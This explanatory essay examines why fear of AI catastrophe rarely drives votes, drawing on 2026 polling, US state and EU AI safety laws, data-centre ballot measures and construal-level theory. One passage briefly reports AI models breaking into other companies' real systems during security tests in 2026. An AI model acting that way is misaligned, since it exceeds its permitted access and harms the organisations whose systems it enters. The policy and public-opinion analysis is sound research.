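# Why abstract future AI risks lose political contests to concrete economic stakes

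## Many people fear an AI catastrophe and few vote on it

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction. Many Americans tell pollsters they take this possibility seriously, but very few of them rank it among the issues that decide their vote. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters across the United States by The Argument, an online magazine where Lakshya Jain directs political data. The survey ran from 29 May to 3 June 2026. It found that 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6% listed AI as one of their top two issues. Exactly a quarter of the sample thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two.

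If 27% of voters thought extinction likely and 25% thought so without ranking AI highly, then only about 2% did both. That is 7% of those who thought extinction likely (rounding means it could be anywhere from about 4% to 11%), compared with 6% of the whole sample who ranked AI highly. So voters who believed AI would probably cause human extinction were hardly more likely than other voters to call it a top issue. Most of the voters who called it a top issue did not think extinction likely, and presumably had some other worry about AI.

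The share of people who fear an AI catastrophe depends heavily on the question asked. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a much higher figure from a September survey, in which 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 38% were very concerned. In another September poll, covered in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. It is easier to admit to concern than to make a forecast. Someone who gives AI a one-in-twenty chance of ending humanity can truthfully say both that extinction is unlikely and that it worries them. Even the strictest of these figures, the 27%, represents more than a quarter of voters.

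### Abstract risk and concrete stakes

Most people have little to picture when a pollster mentions human extinction from AI. Nothing like it has happened before, so there is no past case to show how it might begin or what damage it would do. Experts disagree about when it might happen and whether it will. Nobody can name the victims, who would be everyone or some unknown part of humanity. People also have different events in mind. When a Quinnipiac University poll asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents (programs that act on their own) doing the harm.

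Job losses from AI can be easier to picture than an AI catastrophe. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story about a national poll, includes an interview with Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota. Asked about work, Theusch said, "I can just see a train of self-driving trucks", and described them loading and unloading around the clock on Interstate 35. On the larger danger, he mentioned the film *The Terminator* and added, "I don't know where it's going to land." One truck driver's answers prove nothing about the public, but they illustrate the difference.

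Many workers share the first of Theusch's fears. Saad (2026) reported in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that 27% of American workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points from a year earlier. In March, a Quinnipiac University poll (2026) found that 70% of Americans expected AI advances to reduce the number of job opportunities.

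Electricity bills are concrete in the same way. AI companies train and run their systems in data centres, buildings full of computers that use a great deal of power, and a household that blames a nearby data centre for its electricity bill can point to the amount it owes. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, said in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) that AI faces "a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address". Investment is also concrete, because a company that promises to build in a district can give the legislator a sum, a site and a number of construction jobs.

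Opponents of AI safety rules often make the competitiveness argument, that the rules would make a country lose jobs, investment or its lead over rivals, usually China. President Donald Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development, arguing that China would gain an advantage.

But a lead over China is much less tangible than a wage or a bill. No household would notice losing it in a given month, and the public does not seem to value it especially highly. In the poll that Fortune covered, slightly fewer than half of US adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to pursue competition with China in its handling of AI. About eight in ten gave that rating to keeping AI under human control, and about as many to protecting workers. If the China argument is strong in politics, its concreteness can hardly be the only reason.

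When asked in that poll what the government should do about AI, people rated human control as highly as jobs, so they don't necessarily care less about the abstract danger. The gap appears when AI has to compete with the other issues people vote on.

### Opinion, salience and political weight

Opinion, salience and political weight are easy to confuse. Opinion is what people think about an issue. Salience is how high the issue ranks among those they care about or vote on. Political weight is how much the issue affects who wins office and what officials then do.

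Jain drew a comparison with abortion when discussing The Argument's poll. Ending *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 Supreme Court ruling that protected abortion rights, was already unpopular before the Court overturned it in 2022, but this did little harm to Republicans while the change was hypothetical. After the Court acted, many more people began to vote on the issue, and Republican candidates lost votes in a way that earlier polling had not shown. Jain expects views on AI to move similarly if the harm becomes real. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who took part in the same discussion, worried that it would take a crisis to make AI matter more to voters.

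The same poll offers a little evidence for this. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries except software engineering and manufacturing, the two where workers already have the most exposure to AI. But this is only two industries, and people may have had other reasons to protect them, since manufacturing had a special place in American politics long before AI.

Pollsters measure salience in several ways, and the results differ widely. Gallup asks people to name the country's most important problem in their own words. In May 2026, Gallup (2026) recorded 37% naming some economic problem, with the high cost of living the most common at 15%. In June, The Argument let each voter pick two issues, and 6% picked AI. In an October survey of 1,119 adults, reported by EconoTimes, 85% named the economy among the most important issues in their vote, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care,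 64% the war with Iran and 35% AI. Those shares add up to 337%, so the average respondent named more than three of the five issues. Most of the difference between 6% and 35% for AI must come from how many issues people could pick, rather than from a change in opinion between June and October.

The order of issues does hold steady across the polls. The economy came first in Hartig's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), where 84% of registered voters called it very important to their vote in the November congressional elections. It also led in Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026), along with health care and the Iran war. On election day, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten chose the state of democracy.

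In January 2026 AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, but it had gained more than any other issue over the previous year, according to the American polling firm Blue Rose Research (2026).

Political weight is harder to measure, and it depends partly on what politicians believe about voters. In April, Punchbowl News, an outlet that covers Congress, asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in November. In the survey, *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 93% picked inflation and the cost of living, and 6% picked AI and data centres. Staff of the two parties differed widely on some issues, such as health care, but hardly at all on these two. A lawmaker who takes advice from these staff has little reason to think that voting against an AI safety bill will hurt their chances at the next election, although 86% of adults told Quinnipiac University Poll that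 they would support independent safety standards even if development slowed as a result.

Another reason few people vote on AI is that people can vote on an issue only when candidates differ on it. In July 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. These people may care a good deal about AI, yet the issue may not help them choose a candidate. This could change, because fear of AI has begun to divide along political lines. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 about AI causing the end of humanity. By 2026, the figures were 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives.

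### Four explanations, and how to read the evidence for them

There are several competing explanations for the gap between fear and votes, and more than one can be true. One is that an AI catastrophe feels psychologically distant, meaning remote in time, space, social closeness or likelihood, so people think about it in general terms that have little influence on an actual choice. Another is that people judge a danger by their gut reaction to it, which is weak for a harm that nobody has seen. A third is that political incentives work against prevention, because voters more readily reward relief after a disaster, and the companies that would pay for a safety rule are well organised to fight it. The last is that voters and lawmakers are weighing the two sides reasonably, since the chance of an AI catastrophe is very uncertain and the costs of regulation are better known.

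A poll like The Argument's can't show which of these views is right, because they all predict the gap it found. Much of the better evidence comes from survey experiments, which randomly assign respondents to different texts or questions so that researchers can attribute differences in the answers to the wording. For example, one group might read that a safety law would prevent a disaster and another that it would eliminate jobs, and then both groups say whether they support the law. This design is good for measuring a message's effect in the minutes after people read it, but much weaker for measuring whether the effect lasts or changes how people vote.

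Researchers usually report the result as an effect size, written as d or in standard deviations (SD), which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. A standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. Suppose support for a law averages 50 on a 100-point scale, with a standard deviation of 25, and a message raises the average to 55. Then d = (55 − 50) / 25 = 0.2, which researchers usually call small, while 0.8 counts as large. If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 means that about 58% of the people who saw the message score above the average of those who did not, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

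### When economic stakes count against AI companies

The side that wants fewer rules for AI does not always win when a political contest is about the economy. Between 2023 and 2026, lawmakers rejected or weakened some safety measures on economic grounds but passed others. In a survey at the end of May 2026, YouGov (2026) found that more Americans expected AI to affect the economy negatively than positively. Workers who fear for their jobs and residents who fear higher bills have concrete economic reasons to want AI companies restrained.

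Data centres are the clearest case. In a September Quinnipiac poll reported by EconoTimes, 72% of adults opposed building one in their community and 21% supported it. Gallup found in October that 30% of registered voters rated data-centre construction extremely important to their vote for Congress. That is well below the 47% who said the same of the situation in Iran, but high for a construction issue. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported from exit polls (interviews with people who have just voted) that data centres were a major factor for over half of midterm voters, though not their most important issue.

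It is less clear whether this opposition decided any races. In Ohio, where data centres were an issue in the Senate campaign, CBS News (2026) found that voters who opposed having one in their community backed the Democrat, Sherrod Brown, who won. But big majorities opposed local data centres in every closely contested Senate state, and a winning candidate will usually carry a group that large whatever the reason for the victory. Nationally, most Republicans also opposed a data centre in their area, yet Republicans voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

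## How AI safety measures fared against economic objections, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, economic objections had little influence on AI policy. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was asking governments to license the most powerful models, and world leaders met in Britain for a summit on AI safety. Two years later the US government was trying to stop the states from regulating those models, partly because it feared losing a race with China. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared the period's laws through June 2026 in *Toward a Federal Framework*. It concluded that the strictest bills had failed, while modest ones, close to what AI companies already did, had become law. Events since then mostly fit that conclusion, though a few measures that were not at all modest also succeeded.

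### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener to prevent AI from causing mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It covered models that cost at least $100 million to train and needed more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a scale that few if any models had reached. Developers would have had to adopt safeguards, report safety incidents within 72 hours and keep the ability to shut their models down completely, which both critics and supporters called a kill switch. The bill would also have placed duties on outside auditors and the companies that supply computing power for training.

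California Chamber of Commerce president Jennifer Barrera said in a CalChamber statement that SB 1047 "would have stifled AI innovation" and endangered the state's position as the global hub of the industry. Experts told CSIS that even committed European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored how models would be used, applying strict standards to large models even for routine tasks, whether or not they handled sensitive data or made critical decisions. He wanted any rules to rest on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities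 were developing.

Newsom's economic argument was brief. He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and warned against curtailing innovation. He did not mention China, job losses or companies leaving the state. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting. But he contrasted the bill with more than a dozen others he had signed in the previous 30 days, which dealt with "specific, known risks".

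A veto message is a public justification, and it may leave out the governor's main reason. Newsom's objections also conflict with each other. Senator Wiener complained in a statement that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Wiener added that the veto left companies facing "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

The bill Newsom signed a year later better shows what he would accept. On the day of the veto, he announced that experts would help the state work out how to regulate AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, testing by outside evaluators and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener rewrote another bill, SB 53, along these lines, and Newsom signed it in September 2025 after what The New Republic's *Risk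 Assessment* called a years-long lobbying battle.

SB 53 applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models pass the same 10²⁶ threshold. They must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce the risk of a catastrophe, which the law defines as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage. They usually have 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Wiener left out the kill switch and the duties on computing companies. A requirement to hire an outside evaluator was added to the bill in July 2025 but removed before the final vote, so companies only have to disclose whether they used one.

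These changes did little to address Newsom's first objection to SB 1047, that it covered only the largest models. SB 53 has the same limit, and its revenue test narrows it further. CSIS describes an earlier draft that would have let the state's attorney general recommend adding smaller developers if they became dangerous, but legislators dropped that provision too. SB 53 did require less of the companies it covered. This suggests that the cost of compliance mattered more to the outcome than the veto message implied, though SB 53 also followed the experts' advice on transparency, and Newsom had asked for rules based on expert advice. The law took effect in January 2026.

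### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, that version would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks. Governor Kathy Hochul responded with a complete rewrite that copied SB 53 almost word for word. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes a stalemate, followed by a compromise that she signed on 19 December.

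The bill's sponsors lost the ban on releasing unsafe models, along with the outside evaluations and whistleblower protections in the original bill. They kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, much shorter than the 15 days California's SB 53 usually allows. They also won a new state office to oversee AI and a requirement that companies describe their safety measures in detail. One sponsor, Assembly Member Alex Bores, said that the result "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety".

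The economic objection in New York was mainly about conflicting state rules. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributed the changes to the bill to pressure from the technology industry, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger limits. When Hochul signed, the industry group Tech:NYC (2025) praised her for bringing the act close to California's law, because companies working in several states would face more consistent rules.

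One of the changes is hard to reconcile with the competitiveness argument. The legislature's version used the cost of computing to decide which companies the act covered, while the final version uses a revenue threshold of $500 million. City & State pointed out that the original test would have covered Chinese AI companies, which generally have lower revenues. So the change made the act easier on business, but also more likely to cover American companies and not their Chinese rivals.

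New York opened its RAISE Act registration portal for AI developers on 10 November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Companies have until 1 January 2027 to register and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois went further than California and New York, which had both dropped a requirement for compulsory outside audits. Its legislature approved SB 315 with that requirement in 2026, and the law takes effect in 2027. Industry had fiercely opposed audits elsewhere, so Illinois is the clearest evidence that a demanding provision can become law. Broadly similar bills are before legislators in Massachusetts and in Michigan, where a Republican introduced one.

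Some people who usually favour light regulation now support disclosure laws. In October 2026, *Regulating the Frontier*, from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, called mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

### The attempt to bar state laws

While states were writing these laws, Republicans in Washington were trying to override them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Supporters of federal pre-emption, which replaces state laws with national ones, argued that dozens of different regimes would slow American companies down. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, put the case in terms of an "AI Cold War" in his congressional testimony, *AI at a Crossroads*. He counted more than 1,000 AI bills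 pending across the country and said that allowing a patchwork of state laws would amount to "shooting ourselves in the foot" just as the race with China began.

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on state AI regulation from the budget bill. The vote was a heavy defeat for the competitiveness argument, but the margin exaggerates how many senators disagreed with it. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Many opponents were defending laws on child safety, deepfakes and musicians' rights, or the states' power to legislate. The vote shows that a blanket ban had almost no defenders left by the end, but it is much weaker evidence about whether senators cared about catastrophic AI risk.

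After Congress declined to override state AI laws, President Trump tried to curb them by executive order. On 11 December 2025 he directed the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging those laws, and he made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, sought comment on a statement that federal rules implicitly override some state AI laws. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has maintained throughout that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state laws.

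Colorado still backed down from its 2024 AI Act, which dealt with discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending rather than with catastrophic risk. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that centers on notifying people. Butler's group said the new law removed many safety and testing requirements.

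California and New York kept their laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump's order (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). In September 2026, a White House official repeated the competitiveness argument to Newsday, saying that conflicting state laws would undermine the country's "ability to lead in the global AI race".

Congress has meanwhile moved closer to the states' position. In June two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, circulated a draft that would have blocked state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding new duties for AI developers only in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the areas that the California, New York and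 Illinois laws cover. But on 19 November Trahan called for the federal rules to be a minimum, so that more protective state laws would stand. Democrats will take control of the House in January 2027. At the end of November 2026, no federal statute yet overrode state AI laws.

### Paris, Brussels and the turn to investment

International policy moved in the same direction as US policy. Governments held a safety summit in Britain in 2023, and 20 AI companies signed voluntary safety commitments in Seoul the next year. France named the third meeting, held in Paris in February 2025, the AI Action Summit. President Emmanuel Macron used the summit to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI. The US vice president, JD Vance, told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and warned that heavy regulation could kill the industry. India called the 2026 meeting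 the AI Impact Summit.

AI safety mainly lost attention at the Paris summit, though the size of the setback is hard to judge because the earlier summits had produced only voluntary promises. Britain and the United States both dropped "safety" from the names of their government AI testing institutes around this time. But the central idea of the Seoul commitments, that developers should publish how they handle severe risks, later became law in California, New York and Illinois.

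The European Union moved to delay binding AI rules it had already passed. Its AI Act became law in 2024, and the strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and education, were due to apply from August 2026. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, warned in a 2024 report that regulation was holding back European technology companies. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, arguing that companies needed simpler rules and that the technical standards were not ready. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the duties to December 2027 for most of these systems and August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

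The EU did not postpone the duties closest to catastrophic AI risk. Developers of the largest general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and secure the models against theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect these models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). The postponed high-risk duties would have fallen on thousands of ordinary businesses across Europe. Only a few companies, most of them American, build the largest models, so postponing the rules for those models would have done less for European competitiveness.

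### The break-ins of 2026 and the White House accord

AI risk became less hypothetical for politicians in 2026. In April the American company Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of security flaws in widely used software without human help. The Trump administration briefly considered requiring government review of the most powerful models before release. Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to the president, spoke of an order under which companies could release models only after they had been "proven safe". The order Trump issued in June made the review voluntary.

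Between July and September, several companies disclosed that their AI models had broken into other companies' real systems during security tests. Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible harm that pushes an issue onto the political agenda. The break-ins were a mild example, since they caused nothing like a catastrophe, but they gave lawmakers specific incidents to cite.

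Lawmakers responded mostly with proposals. Hochul said in September that New York could look into safeguards such as a kill switch (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Newsom had already put forward kill-switch proposals, two years after vetoing a bill that contained one. In Congress, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wrote a bill that would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. As recently as June, CSIS found that the kill switch had lost support among legislators and that none of the newer state bills it studied in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York included one.

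The break-ins can't explain all of this. Lieu announced the federal bill on 23 July, a week before the first disclosure that Anthropic lists in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In September, executives at several AI companies also called for an industry-wide slowdown, which may have influenced politicians as much as the incidents did. European regulators already had the power to act, and by early December the Commission was planning formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report.

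Trump, who had called warnings about AI a "hoax", responded by making an agreement with the companies. On 29 September he met technology leaders at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026). The commitments in the document, formally named the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, are voluntary.

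The accord has since become more specific. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Legislators removed outside auditing from the California and New York bills, so the companies have promised the White House something those states do not require. However, the promise is voluntary, so a company can abandon it without breaking the law.

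### Data centres on the ballot

Economic arguments suffered their clearest defeats of 2026 in votes on data centres, which had little to do with catastrophic AI risk. On 3 November, voters took the side against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, approving 27 that limited or opposed construction and rejecting 13 that would have helped or endorsed it (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). Of the 27 approved measures, five were complete bans and twelve were partial bans, some of which applied only to large facilities. The exception was Harwood, a small city in North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for data centres and certain other developments.

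Supporters of data centres could offer benefits that usually appeal to voters. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists jobs, investment, new infrastructure and property tax revenue among them. Opponents had equally concrete concerns about electricity, water, noise and land. Some voters also doubted the promise of jobs. Brent Buchanan, head of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, heard focus group participants describe data centres as "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works".

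Governors had noticed voters' anger about data centres before the election. Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, promoted a $20 billion Amazon data-centre investment in June 2025. By August 2026 he was announcing binding standards on developers' electricity costs and water use, and his Republican opponent was offering a statewide moratorium (Garekar, 2026, *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states*). Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas and a supporter of AI, asked for an audit of data-centre development. In New York, Hochul ordered a one-year halt to building large data centres.

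The 40 results are not a fair sample of the country. Ohio and Illinois held 28 of the 41 votes, and measures like these tend to reach the ballot in places where a project has already caused a fight. Nine of the 41 were non-binding, so voters could express disapproval without giving up a project.

Among voters in Cygnal's post-election polling, AI was "the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote", according to Buchanan, quoted in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). The same respondents named AI companies and data centres among the industries that Democrats should crack down on, along with health insurers and drug companies. The one percent figure comes from a single firm, which asked what drove people's votes. Exit polls that asked directly about data centres found that they played a much larger role.

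The two results are compatible because an issue doesn't have to be salient to decide a vote on a ballot measure. Someone voting on a data-centre ban faces a single question, so even a weak preference is enough to decide their vote.

### What lost, what won and what the winners had in common

The table gives the position of each measure in early December 2026.

| Measure | Main economic objection | Outcome |
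|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | It would stifle innovation and cost the state its lead | Lost to a veto in September 2024 |
| SB 53, California | As for SB 1047 | Won after narrowing; in force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Conflicting state rules would burden companies | Won after narrowing; enforcement starts in January 2027 |
| SB 315, Illinois | As for the RAISE Act | Won with compulsory audits; takes effect in 2027 |
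| Colorado AI Act | Federal officials objected to "onerous" state laws | Passed in 2024, then gave way to a weaker law in May 2026 |
| State power to regulate AI | A patchwork would help China | Survived the 99 to 1 vote; the executive challenge continues |
| EU duties on high-risk systems | Compliance would hold back European companies | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU duties on the largest models | As for high-risk systems | Won; enforceable since August 2026 |
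| Federal review before release | Regulation would slow the race with China | Became voluntary in June 2026 |
| White House accord | As for federal review | Voluntary; first deadline on 31 December 2026 |
| Local limits on data centres | Towns would lose jobs, investment and tax revenue | Won 40 of 41 votes in November 2026 |

Three binding state laws on catastrophic AI risk have passed since SB 1047 failed, and two of them lost important provisions on the way. Most of what survived costs the companies little, because the main requirement is to publish a safety framework, which the leading developers were already writing under the Seoul commitments. The laws apply only to a handful of very large companies. They mostly avoided the economic argument by giving opponents less to object to. CSIS describes the shared measures as a minimum that everyone involved could accept, and doubts that they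 are enough.

These cases can't show why that pattern occurred. Legislators would drop the most costly parts of a bill whether they judged the risk too uncertain to justify them or gave in to organised pressure. The cases also don't represent AI legislation as a whole, since most of the hundreds of AI bills that state legislators have introduced never attracted this much attention.

In the data-centre votes, by contrast, voters approved outright bans that could cost a town a great deal of investment. A measure can clearly pass despite its cost when people can see what they would be protecting. But each vote was on a single question, no governor could veto the result, and none of the 41 measures concerned catastrophic AI risk, so the votes can't show how SB 1047 would have done if Californians had voted on it directly.

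## The view that distant risks are thought about too abstractly to count

The data-centre votes were about buildings that would stand close to the voters' homes. An AI catastrophe has no specific location or agreed date, and construal-level theory offers a reason why that could reduce its political weight. The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman proposed in this theory that people think about distant things in general terms and near things in detail, and that this changes their choices. If they are right, a voter can sincerely fear human extinction and still overlook it when making a decision.

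### From "far away" to "low priority"

The theory covers distance in time, space and likelihood, as well as social distance, meaning how unlike oneself the affected people are. An AI catastrophe probably seems remote to most people in several of these ways.

In *Temporal Construal*, Trope and Liberman (2003) call the way someone mentally represents an event a "construal". An abstract construal keeps the gist, especially the purpose of an action, while a concrete one includes details of how and in what circumstances the action happens. In one of their examples, a researcher running a study could think of it abstractly as "advancing science" or concretely as entering that morning's data.

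In construal level theory, the link between distance and abstract thinking comes from ordinary experience. People rarely know the details of something a year away, and they can usually put off the decisions that would require them. So they start from general knowledge and goals, and think about particulars as the date approaches. Over time they come to associate distance with general thinking, and they go on thinking abstractly about a distant event even when they know just as much about it as about a near one. This last claim distinguishes the theory from the familiar point that people know less about the far future.

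Abstract thinking affects choices because people judge an event by whichever features they have in mind. Trope and Liberman compare "helping another person" with giving a dollar to a homeless person in the New York subway late at night. The general description is more attractive than the detailed one, so they expect the act to appeal more to people who imagine doing it in the distant future. In an earlier paper, *The Role of Feasibility and Desirability Considerations* (1998), Liberman and Trope had students choose between real academic assignments, some more interesting and some easier. Interest mattered more to students choosing for the distant future, while difficulty mattered more to those choosing for the near future.

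At its strongest, the argument applied to an AI safety law is that the law's costs are near, so a legislator can picture them in detail, down to the company that might leave the district. The harm it would prevent is remote, so it remains a general claim that AI could destroy humanity. That claim is enough to worry people when a pollster asks about the danger on its own. But when the danger competes with a job or an electricity bill, people are making a near-term decision, which they base on particulars, and the danger has none. This would explain why Americans rate keeping AI under human control as highly as protecting workers, yet seldom base their votes on AI.

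One step in this argument is doubtful even if the theory is correct. Trope and Liberman predict that general considerations gain weight as an event becomes more distant, and preventing human extinction is a very general and widely shared goal. The theory could therefore predict strong support for a strict safety law that takes effect in ten years, since its costs would be distant too. Keller, Marsh and colleagues (2022), in *A systematic review of the psychological distance of climate change*, note that the theory doesn't necessarily imply that people will do more about an issue once it feels close. Closeness is supposed to make people attend to concrete information such as costs and benefits, and distance to make them rely on broader values such as political ideology. In a dispute over AI rules, attention to concrete costs could easily help opponents of the rules.

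The view therefore claims both that distance makes people think more abstractly and that it lowers their support for policies against a danger. Either claim could be true without the other, and researchers have tested them in different ways.

### The original experiments

To test the claim about thought, psychologists have to measure how abstractly someone is thinking, and they most often use the Behavior Identification Form, which Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner published in 1989. It lists 25 everyday activities and offers two descriptions of each. For "locking a door", the choices are "putting a key in the lock", which describes how to do it, and "securing the house", which describes why. A person's score is the number of times they choose the "why" description.

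In the first study of their 1998 paper, Liberman and Trope gave 19 of these activities to 32 people, asking some to imagine doing them tomorrow and others to imagine doing them next year. The "next year" group chose more abstract descriptions, with an effect size of d = 0.92. If scores follow a bell curve, about 82% of that group would score above the average of the "tomorrow" group. But with so few participants, the estimate was very imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.18 to 1.66, or from less than small to very large.

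Eight years later, Fujita, Henderson and colleagues (2006), in *Spatial Distance and Mental Construal of Social Events*, did the same for distance in space. They asked 68 students at a New York university to imagine moving to a new apartment, either just outside the city, under three miles away, or outside Los Angeles, over 3,000 miles away. The students then chose between descriptions of 13 activities in the new home, and those who imagined Los Angeles chose more abstract ones (d = 0.55). In a second study, people also used more abstract language when recalling events they were told had happened far away.

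Hundreds of experiments followed. In 2015 Soderberg and colleagues pooled 125 studies of distance and abstraction, and estimated the effect of distance in time at about d = 0.5. They also found some sign of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results over others. This bias is especially serious for small studies. A study of 32 people can detect only a very large difference, so small studies that find an effect and get published will tend to exaggerate it.

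Larger studies gave the theory less support. Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood (2021), in *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?*, list an unpublished 2009 experiment on 897 people that found a small effect in the opposite direction (−0.18). They then ran their own experiment, after publicly committing to a method of analysis. Students at the University of California, Davis, selected the date one day or one year ahead, spent a minute imagining their life at that time and completed the full form. The researchers excluded students who got the date wrong, which left 485. Students who imagined the following year chose on average 13.9 abstract descriptions out of 25, compared with 12.6 for those who imagined the next day (d = 0.28). This supports the theory, but the effect is less than a third of the size that Liberman and Trope found.

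### Why warnings of extinction might fail

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, November 2025) makes the fullest psychological case that the danger is too remote for people to act on. Written for people who want stronger AI rules, it argues that warnings of extinction have won a great deal of press coverage without building a public movement, and it attributes that failure to three features of human psychology.

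One explanation is that people avoid thinking about death. Trippenbach and colleagues rely on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people anxious, and that people protect themselves by clinging to their existing beliefs and avoiding or rejecting the reminder. A stark warning like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" may therefore catch people's attention and then lead them to dismiss it. In a footnote, they suggest that people already active in AI safety are unusual in being able to hear such a message and act on it, which would explain why campaigners expect it to work on everyone else.

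Experiments show that people also badly underestimate exponential growth, including highly educated people who know about the bias. If one grain of rice is placed on the first square of a chessboard and the number doubles on each square after it, the full board holds more than 18 quintillion grains. The argument for acting quickly on AI depends partly on AI systems speeding up their own development, so that progress compounds. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that someone who expects steady progress instead will find scenarios of rapid change unrealistic. In terms of construal-level theory, that person would place the danger further away in time.

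The last barrier is that nobody has lived through an AI takeover, and people remember information better when it relates to themselves. Films such as *The Terminator* show one, but Trippenbach and colleagues think such films make a serious warning sound like a Hollywood plot. *The Day After* seems to be a counterexample, because this 1983 television film raised concern about nuclear war on a scale that had never happened. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that two cities had already suffered nuclear attack, and that millions of people still remembered the bombing of other cities during the Second World War.

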